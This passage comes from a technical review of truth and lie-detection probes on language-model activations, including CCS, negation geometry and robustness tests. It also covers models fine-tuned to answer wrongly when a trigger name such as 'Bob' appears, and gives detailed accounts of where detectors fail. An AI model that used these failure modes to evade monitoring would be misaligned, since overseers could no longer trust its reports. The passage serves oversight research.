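Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) replied in *Truth is Universal* that the model does separate true from false negated statements, but along a different direction than for affirmative ones. On their account, truth occupies a plane spanned by two directions. Along the general direction G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity direction P, true affirmative statements and true negated statements lie on opposite sides.

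Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

t G + t s P.

Suppose G is (1, 0) and P is (0, 2):

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, plain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
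| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction (1, 2), which classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds, the polarity components cancel in the averages and the probe learns (1, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly.

More generally, the probe trained on plain statements points along G + P, and a true negated statement lies at G − P. The statement's score is (G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|². The probe transfers to negated statements if G is longer than P, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gives inverted answers if P is longer.

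Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set out the steps of the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this idea. It needs labels for both truth and polarity:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation, giving a matrix X with one row per statement.
2. Find the truth direction by least squares, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where y holds a 1 for each true statement and a −1 for each false one.
3. Use logistic regression to find a second direction, which separates plain from negated statements.
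4. Score each activation along both directions and combine the two scores with the usual logistic formula.

In *Truth is Universal*, this classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues found the same plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. The plane explains the failure on negated statements while still allowing that the models represent truth.

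### Probing every layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on nine tasks that need increasing amounts of work:

| Task | What the statement asserts |
|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts like F0, joined by "and" |
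| F3 | Exactly two of two listed cities are in France |
| F4 | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany |
| F5 | Exactly two of six listed cities are in Germany and one is in Greece |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The false equations miss the right answer by at most 10, so a model can't reject them by rough size alone.

Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on plain statements about cities (F0) was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements (F1), its AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. Because this ranking is inverted, any cut-off either rejects all the true statements or accepts all the false ones. If an overseer has to allow for negated sentences and can't recognise them, the guaranteed weight of a "Yes" from this probe is at most one half,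 which is no evidence.

In the middle layers, however, the F0 probe transferred well to F1. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation associated with truth lies along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. The formula |G|² − |P|² predicts this progression from inverted answers to guessing to successful transfer.

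Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a transitional stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth directions. This limits Bürger and colleagues' claim more than it contradicts it, because a classifier trained on both kinds of statement can still work at later layers, where it has less polarity to correct for. In Garg's comparison, probes trained on plain statements about cities did much better on negated ones in the 13B model than in the 70B model. The same crossing might also explain this difference, because the layers the probes read may lie at different stages in the two models.

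Probes trained and tested on the same task were nearly perfect on F0 to F3 by the early or middle layers, while arithmetic and the longer counting tasks became readable only in much later layers, and less clearly. F3 is easy because a model can solve it by checking two facts, without counting. When probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and hardly changed with four or five.

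Transfer to the harder tasks was worse still. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, where a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. Some of the information was therefore readable and the F3 probe missed it. For arithmetic with several steps, it is less clear that the probe was at fault. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three, but Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the sums, and a model that hasn't worked out the answer by the full stop leaves nothing to read. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed. (Tests on models with planted knowledge, in a later section, offer better control over transfer from easy to hard questions.)

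### What comes before the statement

Some tests change only the text around the statement. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth direction found with the question was almost at right angles to the one found without it. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was present. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe trained on bare statements will work in a conversation.

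Training and testing with the question sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to the facts about cities without the question, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with it. A meaningless sentence of the same length, "Green table running bright", did not have this effect. The question was not enough by itself, because the directions barely changed when Poulis and colleagues left out "Answer". Perhaps the model computes a true-or-false judgment in a common format only when it is about to give one. In the Gemma models, though, the question improved transfer to simple facts from counting rather than from arithmetic.

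Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how premises, statements placed before the one being evaluated, affect probes. A premise adds to the model's local state. If the model reads that four children are playing in some water, a probe should score "The children are wet" higher than it would without that premise. An irrelevant premise should leave the score unchanged.

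The probes were better at responding to relevant premises than at ignoring irrelevant ones. Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, using school science questions without premises. Correct answers scored 0.50 on average without premises and 0.78 with supporting ones, and the score of incorrect answers fell to 0.24 when the premises contradicted them. But unrelated premises moved the scores 0.90 times as far as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters moved them 1.04 times as far. A large part of the probe's response was therefore to the presence of other text, regardless of its content.

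Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama2-13b's activations for the premises along the probes' directions. When they moved true premises towards falsity, the scores of statements that followed from those premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the scores of statements that contradicted them rose. So the model uses something along these directions when it draws inferences, even though irrelevant text also changes the scores.

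### New wording and new sources

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of statements while keeping their content. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words into the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses the labels.

To put most of these changes on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text:

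perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Their design differs from the others in this section because they trained new probes on the altered text. A low score therefore means that true and false statements have become harder to separate, not that the probe was fitted to the wrong kind of sentence. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with the original wording, and the AUROC fell steadily as perplexity rose. Most of the ten models behaved similarly. The decline was steepest in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B. Restricting the test to questions that the model answered correctly raised the scores but did not make the decline less steep.

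Translation harmed probe performance more than its perplexity would suggest. Negation did not harm the non-linear probe's performance, so the activations do separate true from false negated statements when the probe has trained on such statements. Haller and colleagues infer that the defect Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the trained probe, not in the model's representation, which agrees with Bürger and colleagues' explanation. The results on typos are harder to interpret, because heavy noise can make a sentence hard to understand, and failing to understand a sentence is different from losing the knowledge it expresses.

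Most tests on a new dataset change the style, the subject and the way the wrong answers were written all at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated these in medicine. They took 500 exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinician's shorthand notes and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The mean AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775, and it changed as follows:

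| What changed | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.03 |
| Register | −0.10 |
| Source: medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | −0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | −0.21 |

The change of register removed about a third of the probes' advantage over guessing, leaving a score of 0.775 where guessing would give 0.5. The change to MedMCQA removed about three quarters. Mishra and colleagues are therefore a little generous in describing the truth direction as largely robust to register. For one model, the best cut-off also ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the registers, so a cut-off chosen for textbooks could fail badly on clinical notes even where the probe still ranked statements well.

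The drop on MedMCQA is puzzling because its subject and exam type are so similar to those of the training set. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of the training set while keeping the answers fixed, and the AUROC barely moved (0.559 against 0.561). Specialty and register together could not explain the whole drop either. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, though they did not test this directly. If so, the probes had partly learned what a wrong answer looks like in one exam.

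### One truth feature or several?

These failures have two possible explanations. The first is that a language model has no single truth feature, only separate features for different kinds of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Orgad and colleagues and by Azizian and colleagues in which truth directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. The second explanation is that the model has a general truth feature, but a probe trained on one kind of statement mixes it with other things. Bürger and colleagues' plane is an example.

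Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer doesn't establish whether a model has a general truth direction or only specialised ones, because the probe may have missed the general direction. Successful transfer doesn't rule out additional, specialised directions either. They propose that both kinds exist, along with directions that work for some groups of subjects but not others.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical ("I told the jury the correct information"). Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. This suggests that the common feature is wider than truth, because the fictional statements are not literally true and the ethical ones describe good and bad conduct. Something like "what one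 would approve as the right answer" would fit all five.

The probes failed on two datasets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, a user who claims expertise in science prefers a particular answer, and the model counts as lying if it abandons its earlier answer to agree. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and true ones count as lies.

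These failures are weaker evidence against a truth feature than they appear. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have been persuaded. In the second dataset, the labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each, which they take as evidence for a general direction. But to do well on the second dataset, that probe has to give high scores to false statements, so it can't be a sound test of whether a statement is true. It may instead detect honesty relative to what the user expects.

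Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer between two datasets almost perfectly. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, and a matrix Σ of the test activations' covariances, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

Without Σ, this is the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two directions. Including Σ discounts directions along which the activations hardly vary, which is most of them, since the data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Suppose the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activation coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. The adjusted measure is (4 − 0.09)/(4 + 0.09), or about 0.96, because both probes give nearly the same scores to actual inputs.

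The adjusted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So the near-right angles that others reported may overstate how different the probes are. However, the adjusted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the test domain. Unsurprisingly, a probe transfers well if it ranks inputs much as a probe trained on that domain does. The measure explains transfer after the fact, but an overseer can't use it to predict failure in a new domain without labels from that domain.

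Two further experiments bear on whether the directions are real features of the model. Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still did well on the domain they were trained on but were near chance on others, so the activations do contain specialised information. They then added the directions to an 8B model's activations while it answered factual questions. Most specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. One explanation they offer is that the model uses the specialised directions and the general one is only a sum of them. However, the test favoured directions trained on facts, because the general direction also reflected the data on agreeing with users.

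On current evidence, the second reading explains negation well, because the inverted answers follow from the geometry and disappear at later layers. For lying and multi-step problems, neither reading has clear support. The dispute also matters less to an overseer than it may seem, because a general truth direction is of little use if finding it requires labels from every new domain.

### Attempts to improve transfer

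Broader training data is the best-supported remedy. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks. Ying and colleagues' own joint training is weaker evidence, because every test domain was also in the training data.

Adding a particular kind of variety to the training data has produced smaller gains. When Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on all four registers, mean AUROC rose by 0.061 on the three other than textbook prose and fell by up to 0.03 on textbook prose. Averaged over all four, this probe did no better than one trained only on patients' wording (0.729 against 0.728). When Schouten and colleagues trained probes with premises present, the relative effect of unrelated premises in the science example fell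 from 0.90 to 0.58. Part of that drop comes from a stronger response to relevant premises, because the effect of unrelated premises is measured relative to that response.

Training data also has to vary in ways that break the correlation between truth and confounding concepts. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) called for such data in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* after many detectors failed on models playing characters with false beliefs.

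Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took the opposite approach by giving the probe less information. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions as various characters, such as a spin doctor, a whistleblower or a flatterer, and averaged the activations for each character. They found the three directions along which these averages varied most and trained probes only on an activation's position along them. A probe with three inputs has far fewer accidental features to pick up than one with thousands.

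These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where the ordinary probes had done worst. They lost some accuracy when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The targets were deception and sycophancy, so the method has not yet been shown to help with the truth of statements. The test sets held between 22 and 201 examples each, so the results for single pairs are uncertain. The researchers also chose the characters with the target behaviours in mind. A kind of deception that none of the characters displays might lie outside the three directions altogether, where the probe could not detect it.

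## Finding truth from consistency without labels

A probe trained on labels can learn only from statements that people can already judge. Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features of a model's activations to have this structure, so searching for it might find the model's latent knowledge, even on questions that nobody can answer.

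### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has five steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, with one text answering "Yes" and the other "No", and record the model's activation for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This is meant to remove the difference in the final word.
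3. Fit a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, choosing the weights that minimise the loss below, averaged over all pairs.
4. For each question, average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes": p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].
5. Decide whether a high p̃ means "Yes" or "No", because the loss leaves this open.

The loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

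The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also achieves this, so the second term, the confidence loss, requires at least one of the probabilities to be near 0. For a question whose answer is "Yes", five probes would have these losses:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
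| Confident and wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that is always right has the same loss as one that is always wrong, so step 5 is necessary. Burns and colleagues used the test labels for this step, taking whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to do it without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that the probe puts this joint statement in is then the false one. This assumes that the model can evaluate conjunctions and that the two groups are the true and the false statements.

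### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, topic classification and questions about a passage. One model had already trained on nine of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages:

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Calibration here means shifting the model's answers so that half of them fall on each side. The four-point gain closed about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels. It varied by model, from a gain of 12.7 points on T5 to a loss of 2.2 on RoBERTa.

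Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS stays accurate when the prompt encourages a model to answer falsely. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers before the question had much the same effect, so the extra text may simply have confused the model. In that case, the experiment doesn't show a model that knows the truth while imitating falsehoods.

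### What the loss rewards

As a knowledge algorithm, CCS respects negation whatever probe it finds. Swapping the "Yes" and "No" texts changes p̃ to ½[p⁻ + (1 − p⁺)], which equals 1 − p̃, so a "Yes" to one answer always comes with a "No" to the other. This guarantee applies only to the two answers in a pair and doesn't cover a negated question such as "Are cats not mammals?".

The confidence loss pushes the probe towards definite answers. Burns and colleagues interpret it as the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. But the loss also penalises a probe for scoring both answers 0.5 when the agent is ignorant. As shown earlier, an algorithm that always picks one side can be sound only for an agent that is never ignorant. CCS therefore trains the probe to give consistent and definite answers, but these answers can all be wrong.

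### Why any yes-or-no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Toss a coin for each question and let r be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = r and p⁻ = 1 − r:

- The consistency loss is [r − (1 − (1 − r))]² = (r − r)² = 0.
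- The confidence loss is min(r, 1 − r)² = 0, because either r or 1 − r is 0.
- The averaged answer is p̃ = ½[r + 1 − (1 − r)] = r.

The probe outputs the coin tosses as its answers and has the lowest possible loss. The same proof works if r instead records whether the question has more than ten words, or what a particular person would answer.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, as those of real probes do. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on those questions flips every answer in the set but leaves the loss unchanged. The answers flip because p̃ becomes 1 − p̃. The quantity inside the consistency loss only changes sign, so its square stays the same. For the confidence loss, Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only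 reorders these four numbers. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, and each has a probe with the same loss as the original. An overseer who has only the loss again cannot tell which pattern is correct, like the agent with two trivial algorithms.

The theorems allow any probe, but CCS uses linear probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express these alternatives, and that training may not find them. A linear probe can memorise the coin tosses for a small training set, but it can't predict tosses the model never saw, so its loss on new questions would be high.

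In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the probes' loss on new questions and found that it was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than giving every answer a probability of 0.4. The probes were often inconsistent on these questions, accepting both answers or rejecting both. They were still accurate because they usually scored the right answer higher than the wrong one.

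Restricting the probe to weighted sums of the activations rules out coin tosses, but the probe could still pick out any yes-or-no feature that such a sum can capture. We need experiments to determine which of these features the method finds.

### Distracting words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes identified the added word 100% of the time. Logistic regression with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

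This result is puzzling at first because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal scores and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Let a be 1 if the text answers "positive" and −1 if it answers "negative", and let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the model encodes a, w and their product aw, each in its own direction. Subtracting the averages removes a, which is the same for all texts with the same answer. The product remains, and equals w in the "positive" text and −w in the "negative" one. These values are opposite within every pair, as the loss requires, and a probe that reads the product answers according to the added word.

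In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion from a character called Alice. CCS and two simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, instead of representing Alice's opinion, the probes may have detected whether her word matched the answer at the end of the text, which would have worked equally well.

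In another experiment, the prompts did not state Alice's opinion but showed her classifying texts by topic. She always answered wrongly when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, while classifying other topics well. This result comes closest to showing that CCS can find a simulated character's beliefs, but it is also the least robust. The simpler methods mostly gave the right topics, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models.

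Even ordinary changes to a prompt can affect the accuracy of CCS. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on claims that included common misconceptions. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt, 73% with instructions to interpret each claim literally and avoid myths, and 76% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor. Logistic regression trained with labels was 81% accurate in all three cases. The wording apparently changed how prominent truth was among the differences within pairs, but not how well a probe trained with labels could read it.

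### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They average the two activations in each pair, group similar averages into clusters, and then subtract each cluster's average "Yes" and "No" activations instead of those of the whole dataset. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, w is always 1 there, so the product aw is the same for every text on one side and the subtraction removes it. Truth should remain, because it takes opposite values within a pair and cancels out of the averages that determine the clusters.

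On Mistral-7B, the remedy had these effects on accuracy:

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalization | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% |

The top principal component is the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. Logistic regression with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so clustering recovered much of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Ordinary CCS was also less vulnerable to the distractors than in the earlier experiments. Alice's opinion brought most of the probes close to chance on the reviews, but only a few predicted the opinion itself.

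The clustering can't remove a competing feature that has the same structure as truth. For example, if most people would accept one answer in a pair, they would reject the other. Popular acceptance therefore cancels out of the averages just as truth does, and the clustering leaves it in place. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate knowledge from simulated knowledge. The method also left the differences between the plain, literal and professor prompts almost unchanged.

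### Where the accuracy comes from

Roger found that probes with random, untrained weights were about 75% accurate on some easy datasets. Choosing the sign with test labels is part of the reason. If two random probes are right 30% and 70% of the time, they average 50%, but reversing the answers of the first makes both 70% accurate. Under this procedure no probe can score below 50%, so the fair comparison for CCS is a random probe. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, made that comparison, averaging over five datasets and the activations of several models:

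| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Top principal component | 73.1% |
| Probe with labels | 86.7% |

The random probes exceeded 50% accuracy by about two thirds as much as CCS did. Burns replied to Roger that the gain can still be large, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. This fairly describes the easiest datasets, but the average gain in this table is only seven points.

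The contrast pairs themselves explain much of the remaining accuracy. Fry and colleagues show that p̃ is above ½ exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Since a higher weighted sum always gives a higher probability, this happens exactly when

θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0,

where θ is the probe's weights and φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the normalized activations. The constant b cancels. The final answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations, and a method can work with these differences directly. The principal-component method finds the direction along which they vary most and answers according to which side of zero a pair falls on. It has no consistency loss, yet it reached 70.1% in the original experiments, about a point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that it agreed with CCS on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

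The outputs of CCS are not reliable as probabilities either. Fry and colleagues trained separate probes on the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe looked far more confident, but it was 52% accurate, while the decoder probe was 98% accurate. An overseer who returned "?" whenever p̃ was near 0.5 would have kept the encoder probe's answers and discarded the decoder probe's more accurate ones.

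Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each part of the loss contributes by training probes on Llama-2-7b with one term at a time:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
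| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which motivated the method, works badly on its own. A probe can satisfy it with a direction along which the activations hardly vary, which makes every output close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and in these datasets one of those directions usually separates true statements from false ones.

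Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative to the amount of variation. For mean-centred activations x⁺ and x⁻, one ratio that expresses this is

R = Σ[θ·(x⁺ + x⁻)]² / Σ[(θ·x⁺)² + (θ·x⁻)²].

R is 0 if the scores in each pair are exact opposites, 2 if they are identical, and about 1 if they are unrelated. Finding the direction with the smallest R is an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly without random starting weights. Ordinary CCS starts from random weights, and on one dataset its accuracy varied between starts with a standard deviation of 16 points.

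Their versions of this method were about as accurate as CCS, but consistency does contribute something. When they read the activations at the final full stop, the top principal component was only 51% accurate on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while CCS reached 98% and 93%. So truth is not always the largest difference within pairs, and looking for opposite scores can help to find it. But CCS was near chance on two other datasets. Schouten and Bloem attribute such failures to pairs that do not isolate a single feature.

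### One truth-like feature or many

The case for CCS now rests on the possibility that truth is the most salient feature that differs within pairs. Burns and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since the top principal component often corresponds to truth and CCS sometimes works with a single unlabelled pair. Burns also suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so an overseer would need little extra information to choose among them.

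Roger tested this by training 20 CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only slightly over the series. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that identifying the model's beliefs could be hard. Burns replied that all 20 probes might divide the statements in the same way. For example, if every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1), each of the three coordinates is a perfect classifier, although there is only one feature. Removing the difference between the average activations of true and false statements reduced accuracy to about 50%, which fits this explanation. Showing that there are several features would require probes that disagree about particular statements.

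Farquhar and colleagues expect such disagreements in capable models, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs could be as coherent as the truth, so further consistency requirements would not exclude it. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and their experiments with Alice support it only weakly. But a test on uncontroversial questions couldn't refute it, because nearly all the candidates agree on those questions.

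### Harder tests and newer methods

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested the kind of negation that CCS ignores. They paired harmful claims about social groups with their negations, followed each by "Yes" or "No", and checked whether the four scores were consistent. In models that had separated harmful from harmless claims, replacing "not" with a meaningless string made the scores less consistent, so the probes on these models were responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. The replacement did not have this effect in the other models. Because the harmless claims were also the socially approved ones, the test can't distinguish a feature for truth from one for approval.

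Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make label-free methods look better than they are. They tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models under three less favourable conditions.

In the first, another feature was more prominent than the one they wanted. For example, one prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods detected the leaning instead. The same methods did well when the prompt asked about leaning.

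The second was an unbalanced training set, such as a collection of computer commands in which 99% or all were safe. Suppose truth has the value 1 in the "Yes" text when the answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". If half the answers are "Yes", the average is 0 and the variance is 1. If 99% are "Yes", the average is 0.98, and normalization subtracts it, leaving 0.02 for nearly every question. The variance falls to about 0.04, so a much weaker feature can become the most prominent one. If every answer is "Yes", the subtraction removes the truth feature entirely. An overseer looking for rare misconduct would face this problem, and without labels could not tell how unbalanced the data were.

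The third condition mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, such as typical liberal and conservative claims. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the value judgements middling scores, which is close to answering "?" where the model has no answer. The confidence loss in CCS instead penalises middling scores.

No method did reliably well under any of the three conditions. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several label-free predictors and adding labels from an easier task, but these changes only partly helped. The easier task was Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" comparisons, a weak choice because probes trained on them can fail even on "smaller than". However, adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets made little difference in preliminary tests.

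Some newer methods apply consistency to a model's outputs instead of its activations. One of them, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones when the training set is small. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to defeat the method. The task was to judge which of two poems was better, and the hidden rule was that the better poem mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't involve the sun. The method can recover a concept already prominent in the model, but it can't identify which concept an overseer has in mind.

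## Models with planted knowledge: testing probes where the answer is known

On ordinary questions, a language model's output, its knowledge and the truth usually match, so a probe can score well by tracking any of them. Researchers can separate them by training a model to know one answer and give another. For example, they might train a model to accept "37 + 15 = 62" when a certain name appears in the prompt and "37 + 15 = 52" otherwise. If the model accepts 62 and a probe on its activations still scores 52 higher, the probe can't just be tracking the model's output.

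Planting knowledge also gives researchers approximate labels for what a model knows, which most tests of truth probes lack. The labels are only approximate because a model may not learn every answer it was trained on.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, set the pattern for such tests. They assembled 12 datasets of two-choice questions, each with correct labels and a second set of labels that follow a systematic error. They then fine-tuned eight models on each dataset separately, meaning that they trained the finished models further on it, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make the systematic error when the name is "Bob". Some of Bob's rules were:

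| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Check whether its longitude is above zero |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Check the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never" |
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Check whether it is the region's largest city |

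The main test combines two shifts that an overseer would face. People can reliably label questions and check that the model is truthful only when the questions are easy for them. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured difficulty by features such as the size of the smaller number in a sum.

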